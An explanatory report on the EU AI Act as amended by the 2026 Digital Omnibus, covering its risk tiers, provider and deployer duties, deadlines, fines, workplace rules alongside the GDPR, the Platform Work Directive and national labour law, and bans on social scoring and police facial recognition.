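# European Union rules on AI at work and in public life: what they require, what they cost firms and what has followed

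## The rules, who must follow them and when they apply

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote, amended the proposal, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, such as employers that screen job applications with software and welfare offices that score claims. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell an AI system in the EU or if somebody uses its output there. Critics expected the Act to burden firms and slow the spread of AI, while supporters expected it to protect people from decisions they can neither see nor contest.

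The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law. It works in much the same way as the EU's rules for toys and lifts, under which the maker checks the product against legal requirements, signs a declaration and remains responsible for the product afterwards. The Act adds protections for fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and compliance with these is harder to test than the strength of a lift cable.

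In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's most demanding part until December 2027 and August 2028. That part includes the rules for hiring software, which nobody has to follow yet as of December 2026.

### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for and bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices. One is emotion recognition at work, so a call centre may not use software to infer from an agent's voice whether the agent is bored or angry, except for medical or safety reasons. The list also includes social scoring and some police uses of live facial recognition.

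High-risk systems form the second level. Companies may sell and use them only if they meet a list of duties. A system can become high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them hiring and managing workers, education, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts; software that sorts CVs is the standard example. Annex I lists older product-safety laws. An AI system that serves as a safety component in a product covered by one of those laws, such as a surgical robot, counts as high-risk if an outside body must check the product.

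A system in one of the fields listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as turning uploaded CVs into a table, and does not profile anyone. The provider makes that judgement itself, records it and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement in 2026, but according to Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the procedure.

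The third level imposes transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that other software can detect its origin. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet both. All other systems, such as spam filters, are almost unregulated. The only duty that applies to them is AI literacy, a mild training requirement for organisations that make or use AI.

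A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into many products, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. The maker of such a model cannot know every use it will have, so its duties concern the model itself. It must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Makers of models in this category must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Makers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate three weeks later, according to the law firm Arendt.

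### Providers and deployers

Most of the Act's duties depend on whether an organisation acts as a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. A bank that uses a CV-ranking tool is a deployer, and if it built the tool itself, it is also a provider.

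Providers carry the heavier duties, but a deployer can become a provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 25, under which a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The last can easily happen by accident. As the article is worded, a personnel department that uses a general office chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

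A firm that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one may have to comply with the rules without that company's help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original maker must help such a firm with documentation, known weaknesses of the system and access for testing. The maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of use could be enough to do so.

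### What the maker of a high-risk system must do

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must start with risk management. It has to identify how the software could harm applicants, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce those risks, test the result and repeat the process for as long as the product is in use. The data it uses to train and test the software must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company must check them for bias. That can require knowing applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law protects closely. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits the use of such data where no other data would do, under strict access controls, and requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

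The company then writes technical documentation detailed enough for an outside authority to judge the system. It builds in automatic logging so that an investigator can later trace what the software did and when. It gives employers instructions that state what the system can do and how accurate it is. It must also design the system for human oversight, so that a recruiter can interpret the ranking, override it and stop the system. The software must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though the Act does not specify that level.

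The provider must have a quality management system, meaning written procedures that set out who is responsible for what, from design and testing to handling incidents. Before the first sale, it must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check of the system against all the requirements. It then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. For almost everything in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself; only biometric systems may need an outside body. Hiring software therefore requires a lot of paperwork, but no outsider has to read it before the product goes on sale.

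Deployers have fewer duties, which include following the system's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. Employers and public bodies have some further duties.

### The calendar

The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the original deadlines.

| Date | What applies from then on | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
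| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for naming national authorities | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for makers of general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
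| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in operation for each member state | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

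Enforcement of some rules in the table starts later than the date shown. The Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the prohibitions, a year and a half after they took effect, so a lack of cases from 2025 is weak evidence that companies obeyed them.

The new duties apply to a high-risk system sold before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as sold before that date if the first unit of its type and model was. A provider that released a CV-ranking tool in 2026 can therefore sell it to new customers in 2028 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, as long as the design has not changed significantly. This rewards early release and discourages improvement, but it is hard to say how much that matters for software that changes every month, because nobody yet knows how large a change authorities will consider significant.

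Existing high-risk systems intended for use by public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not changed. The date appears in a paragraph of Article 111 about systems already in place, so on the more natural reading, a new type of system that an agency buys in 2028 would not get the extra time. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. General-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

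### Why the dates moved

The Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that set out how to meet them. Companies don't have to use these standards, but if a company does, authorities must presume that its system complies unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Without a standard, a provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and defend its answer.

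Those standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. If national members approved a draft at the consultation stage, the bodies would skip the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves months, but companies may adopt a first edition with known faults that are left for the second edition to correct.

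In the summer of 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers quality management systems. It had no legal effect until 14 October 2026, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Only that step creates the presumption of compliance. EN 18286 covers just one of the duties described above, and arguably the easiest to standardise, since it concerns a company's procedures and not how well its software treats people. The other standards were still in development in October. The German standards body published a draft on risk management, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for public comment until 11 November.

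The late standards were the main reason for the postponement, but the European Parliament and Council also cited member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. They wrote that these delays had together produced a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or similar support, but the final law sets fixed dates. Firms can plan around these dates, but the duties will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late a third time, unless the EU legislates again.

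Who writes the standards has become an issue because the standards will determine much of what human oversight and acceptable bias mean in practice, and the experts who draft them are not accountable to voters. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

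### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The voting record of the Council of the European Union (2026) confirms the second date. The two presidents signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Other accounts give different adoption dates. The European Parliament's researchers give 29 May, while *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 8 July.

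Some of its changes loosen the Act. The original text required every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Now they must "take measures to support" it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty remains with firms, although the Commission had wanted to transfer it to itself and the member states. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads the new article to mean that, in practice, a company should keep a record of its training but need not certify anyone's competence.

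Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, may file technical documentation on a simplified form. Those that are independent of larger companies may also run a simpler quality management system. The Omnibus extends the simplified form, but not the simpler quality system, to "small mid-caps", which are larger than SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees.

It also changes the rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before it goes on sale, supervised by an authority and following a plan they have both agreed. A company that follows the plan in good faith is protected from fines under the Act while it learns how to comply. Member states have an extra year to open their sandboxes, alone or jointly. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, may open one for the whole EU, with priority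 for smaller firms.

The high-risk duties no longer apply directly to industrial machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. Parliament also secured a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent. It covers tools built for that purpose and general image generators that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

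In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only bought itself time. That is too harsh for machinery but close to the truth for AI in hiring or public benefits. A large company that sells a CV-ranking tool faces almost the same duties as before, though they apply sixteen months later than planned.

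### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine depends on the rule broken. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU's summary of Article 99. For supplying false information to an authority, it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies, except to small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice. The Omnibus extends this protection to small mid-caps, but not for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties and €35 million for a prohibited practice. Under a separate article, makers of general-purpose models face a maximum of €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.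 Each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems and the organisations that use them, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also has sole responsibility for supervising providers of AI systems that are built on the provider's own general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, it can inspect premises, demand access to the software, accept binding commitments and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on providers that do not comply. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts, critical infrastructure and finance, even when the same company provides the system and makes the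 model.

Similar workplace tools can therefore have different supervisors. If a large AI company sells a hiring tool that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, and a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool. If a start-up sells a similar tool that runs on a licensed model, national authorities supervise both the start-up and the employer. If an authority suspects that a seller supervised by the AI Office is breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

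The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs any use of personal data, by AI or otherwise, and the AI Act leaves it intact. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, restricts how companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms use algorithms to manage people.

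## What the law requires when AI is used on workers

An employer in the EU that uses software to choose, monitor or dismiss people may have to comply with four bodies of law. The AI Act applies if the software counts as AI. The GDPR applies if it processes personal data, which software used on workers nearly always does. The Platform Work Directive applies only to companies that organise work through an app or a website. National labour law also applies, and in some countries it lets employees' representatives block a tool until they and the employer have agreed on it. Article 2 of the AI Act allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better.

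### The AI Act

The ban on emotion recognition is the only one of the AI Act's workplace rules that employers already have to obey. Article 5 forbids selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 therefore treat a tool that infers frustration from the wording of employees' emails as outside the ban. A court could still reject that reading, because the guidelines are not binding and the ban itself does not mention biometric data.

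The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, class tiredness and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off. The exception for medical and safety reasons is needed only when software infers an emotion, and the Commission reads it narrowly. Under its guidelines, general monitoring for stress or burnout does not count as a medical reason, and safety covers only the protection of life and health. A shop therefore could not use the exception to pick out nervous employees who might steal. The guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants. A video-interview tool may transcribe a candidate's answers, but it may not score enthusiasm from the candidate's face.

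Most workplace AI falls under the high-risk rules, through the employment entry in Annex III. The entry covers software intended for recruitment or selection, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers software intended for decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour, and for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. An AI system that gives the best deliveries to couriers who rarely refuse an order is therefore high-risk, while one that gives the next delivery to the nearest courier is probably not covered, because distance is not a personal trait.

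Besides narrow procedural tasks, the exemption in Article 6 covers software that improves work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a reference, and software that only prepares an assessment, for example by translating applications. It also covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and the GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects, including performance at work. A tool that scores or ranks applicants profiles them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter uses its ranking only as a first sort.

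Article 26 requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the system performs and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the employer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities.

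Before first use, the employer must also inform workers' representatives and the workers affected. Another paragraph of the same article requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, which covers job applicants. Neither paragraph gives anyone a right to be consulted or to refuse. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, sums up the employer's duties as informing workers and ensuring human oversight. This summary omits the duties to monitor the system and keep logs, but it fairly describes what employees themselves get.

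Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer has taken on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed, but it covers only systems that chapter classes as high-risk, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it before December 2027.

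### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Until then, the main EU rule on automated hiring and firing is Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to any software, AI or not. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must let people bring in a human, give their view and contest the result. Consent is of little use to employers, because an applicant who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

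Employers could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody confirm whatever the software recommended. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score for the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would lack protection, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must respect even if nobody complains.

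The ruling concerned credit, and it is uncertain how far it applies to recruitment, but the situations are similar. Suppose 900 people apply for a job, software ranks them all, and a recruiter reads the top 30 files and chooses among them. The other 870 are rejected on their scores alone. One difference is that a credit bureau acts for itself, whereas a company that sells hiring software usually processes data on the employer's behalf. Responsibility for an unlawful automated rejection would therefore tend to fall on the employer.

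In February 2025 the Court ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A formula is not enough, and neither is a technical account of every step if the person cannot follow it. The Court suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result. A job applicant, for example, might be told that two more years' experience would have put them on the shortlist. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's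 right to an explanation.

This right to an explanation applies only when there has been an automated decision under Article 22. An employer whose recruiters actually read the files and decide for themselves doesn't have to give an explanation under that provision. Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of that gap, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on the software's output.

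In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package of changes to data law, which is still pending. The new text would turn the right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. It would also state that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. At present, an employer with 50 applicants would struggle to show that it had to let software reject them, because a person could do it. In a note to colleagues, the Oxford labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025) wondered whether a legal right to a human decision should exist at all.

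### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive goes much further than the AI Act or the GDPR, but it covers fewer people. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an analysis by two Human Rights Watch researchers (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). If a platform controls their work, the directive presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also cover self-employed couriers and drivers, and apply to any automated system that monitors people or makes or supports decisions about them, whether or not it uses AI.

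A platform may not use these systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This includes inferring emotions from written text, which the AI Act does not prohibit. The platform also may not use them to process private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. It may not use them to predict whether somebody will join a union or a strike, to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or religion, or to identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database. These limits apply from the start of recruitment.

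A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and what data and criteria matter, and explain individual decisions on request. They must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems affect working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

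A directive binds private companies only once a member state has written it into national law. All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in a Hungarian report on the same count, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, listed only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia. They found that about half of the remaining countries were debating bills and that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

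A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet enforce the directive's ban on automated dismissal against a platform. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, and breaches can lead to large fines. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

### Works councils and national law

National law gives most employees their strongest say over a new tool. In Germany, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which means the employer may not introduce it without the council's agreement. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers almost any software that logs what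 its users do. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

Since 2021 the same law has also mentioned AI by name. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI. If the council has to assess an AI system, it may call in an expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one. Guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal require the council's consent even when AI helps to draw them up.

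French employee representatives have a right to be consulted but no veto. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before it introduces new technology or any means of monitoring staff. It must also inform the committee about its recruitment methods. The committee may commission an expert, with the employer paying 80% of the cost. It normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it uses an expert. The employer can then proceed even if the committee objects, but French courts can suspend a tool that an employer launches before the consultation has ended.

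Italy passed its own AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI and sets up an observatory at the labour ministry to track the effects on employment. For the details of the duty to inform, it refers to an older provision that since 2023 has covered only fully automated systems. It is therefore unclear how much the new law adds when a tool only advises a manager. The Workers' Statute of 1970 is probably a bigger obstacle to monitoring software, because employers generally need a union agreement or a permit from the labour inspectorate to install equipment that can monitor staff remotely.

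### A firm of 300 people buys an applicant-ranking tool

For example, a German manufacturer with 300 employees and a works council might buy AI software that reads applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters a ranked list. The seller would be the provider and the manufacturer would be the deployer. The Platform Work Directive would not apply, because the manufacturer is not a platform.

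As of December 2026, the firm must:

- reach an agreement with the works council before using the tool, because the software logs what recruiters do and scores employees who apply for internal posts;
- carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for systematic evaluations of people that lead to significant decisions, and sign a data-processing contract with the seller;
- tell applicants how it uses their data and, if the score effectively decides, explain the logic and the consequences;
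- have a recruiter make the real decision, or fit the tool into one of the exceptions in Article 22 and offer human review;
- make sure the tool does not infer emotions from video or voice;
- take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it;
- avoid discrimination under equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it.

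From 2 December 2027, the AI Act adds duties to:

- use the tool according to the seller's instructions and give trained people the authority to override it;
- check any input data that the firm controls, such as its own record of past hires;
- monitor the tool, report serious incidents, stop using it if it endangers people's rights, and keep the logs for six months;
- inform the works council, the employees affected and all applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system;
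- explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant who asks, even if a recruiter made the decision.

The firm does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that assess individuals. With 300 employees, it is too big for the concessions to small and medium-sized firms, but it counts as a small mid-cap, so the lower cap on fines applies if it breaches the high-risk duties.

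The second list may not apply for years. The Act's exemption for systems already on the market covers the companies that use them as well as those that make them. If the seller released the tool in 2026 and makes no major changes to its design, the manufacturer will owe none of the new duties, though the first list would still apply.

The first list is also, I would judge, the more demanding one for this firm, mostly because of the works council.

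In a country with weaker consultation rights, the first item would be only a notice, so the AI Act's additions would matter more.

### Tools and harms that the rules miss

The example is a favourable case for the law because every layer covers hiring. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that much everyday management software falls outside both the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act. The Directive protects only people who work for platforms. The Act covers only AI, which it defines as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A warehouse scanner that reports anybody idle for more than ten minutes follows a fixed rule, so it isn't AI under the Act, though it may affect the worker in the same way as a system that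 learned the threshold from data.

The gap in the law's coverage could be wide. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports on a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, and notes that most of the software firms use to manage workers is not AI.

The GDPR and German co-determination both cover the scanner, since neither depends on whether software is AI. Aloisi and De Stefano accept that the GDPR applies but argue that data protection law addresses the wrong problem. An employer can process data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets, unfair shifts or an exhausting pace. This is their best argument, because the GDPR mainly regulates how an employer handles information, and a punishing quota can rest on accurate data. Even on monitoring, where the GDPR should be strongest, Pape notes that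 the regulation leaves room for interpretation about what employers may do.

Health and safety law is the obvious law to apply to work pace. The EU's 1989 framework directive requires employers to prevent all risks at work, but it covers stress and overload only by interpretation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026). National approaches to these risks range from binding rules in Belgium, Sweden and Finland to non-binding guidance in Ireland.

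Employers argue that new law is unnecessary. BusinessEurope (2026), the main EU employers' federation, lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, including the directives on working time, equal treatment and the information and consultation of employees. It asks for a single tool combining the existing requirements, and for help with skills and compliance costs. It warns that further rules would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap, and it rejects the Platform Work Directive as a model because it was designed for a very specific type of company. The German employers' association BDA (2026) complains that too many EU laws already regulate the field. Bitkom's *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry, also calls for streamlining.

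The employers have a point about the applicant-ranking tool. The manufacturer already has seven duties under several laws, and a single summary of them would help it more than an eighth duty. Their case is weaker for the warehouse scanner. Most of the ten laws contain no rule about software that sets the pace of work, and the directive on informing and consulting employees applies only above certain size thresholds and to decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation or contracts. BusinessEurope also notes that algorithmic management extends well beyond AI applications. It says this to warn against disrupting established processes, but it also supports the claim that the AI Act misses much of what it was supposed to cover at work.

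The proposed remedies differ in how far they go. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) sets out eight policy options, including a ban on certain kinds of monitoring, fewer legal grounds for processing workers' data and an explicit test of proportionality. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining over a system's design, because representatives can change very little if they hear about it shortly before installation.

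### AI in machinery

The Digital Omnibus also started a dispute about physical safety. It moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machines and the Commission must write replacements by August 2028. Legislators made the change because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps, according to recital 42, which the legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* cites.

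Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, set out the objection of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act has binding rules on data, cybersecurity and quality management for such systems, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent written for AI. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law lacks. They also fear that legislators will narrow the definition of a "safety component", which could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

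This objection is partly overstated. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside body to check safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and such systems must record data about their safety decisions. The timing also matters less than the unions suggest. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the postponed high-risk duties would not have applied to it before August 2028, the month of the Commission's deadline, so workers lose no protection from the transfer itself before then. They would lose protection if the Commission missed the deadline or copied the requirements incompletely, and nobody can rule that out because the text does not exist yet.

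### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission has promised to address algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act. The European Parliament asked for a directive on the subject in December 2025, and the Commission said it would respond with a legislative act, subject to consultation, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. The Commission must consult employers' organisations and unions twice before it proposes a law on working conditions. In the first round, 12 unions and 22 employers' organisations replied. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and AI as one of five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The stated aims are to make automated decisions more transparent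 and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

The Commission had not adopted a proposal by 1 December 2026. EFBWW, the European federation of construction workers' unions, says 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters that day, ahead of the proposal's publication. No report of its adoption had appeared by 5 December. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped for a proposal in early December.

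The Commission has also not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several separate instruments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. In its reply to the first consultation, ETUC (2026) called for binding legislation on algorithmic management. The union federation industriAll Europe reported that, when the second round opened, ETUC objected to the non-binding measures still among the Commission's options because it thought they would not bring the change workers need.

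Even a proposal for binding rules would take years to affect workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, they would have until the end of 2031 to apply a directive proposed this month.

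## What the law requires when AI is used in public life

Employees can sometimes stop a monitoring tool through their works council, or change jobs, but a person who applies for housing benefit or asylum has to accept whatever software the authority uses. The AI Act bans some of this software and places more duties on public bodies than on private employers, but it also gives police and border authorities exceptions that employers do not get. So far only the bans and the transparency duties apply.

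### Scoring, profiling and sorting citizens

Article 5 bans social scoring by both public bodies and private companies. A social score rates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics, known or predicted. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a tax office that selects returns for inspection. Income and property are relevant data for this, but taxpayers' social habits and internet connections are not.

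The Act also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may not use it to rank residents by nationality, number of children and type of car alone. They may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that predicts which streets will see burglaries is generally outside the ban because it does not assess a person. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A tool that also considers a previous conviction is probably high-risk rather than illegal, and courts will have to decide how much the added fact must contribute to the prediction.

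The law bans using AI to build a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Searching for pictures of one missing person is still legal, and under the guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover image collections that are used only to train an image generator and don't identify anyone.

The Act also bans software that sorts individuals by their faces, voices or other biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Developers may still label a lawful set of photographs to check that it contains enough dark-skinned faces, and some police work is exempt. The Act allows software that infers other sensitive traits from biometric data, such as health, but classes it as high-risk.

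Two more bans cover AI that manipulates people through deception, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges.

The Act bars employers from using emotion recognition on staff. Outside workplaces and schools, it classes the technology as high-risk but does not ban it. A border force could scan travellers' faces for signs of nervousness, for example, if other EU or national law permitted it.

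### Live facial recognition by police

"Real-time remote biometric identification" usually means live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database, without their active involvement and without significant delay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish remote identification from verifying an identity, which is all an airport gate does when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. A gate that also checks the face against a criminal database carries out remote identification. Software that follows a man in a red scarf through a station does neither, because a scarf is not biometric data.

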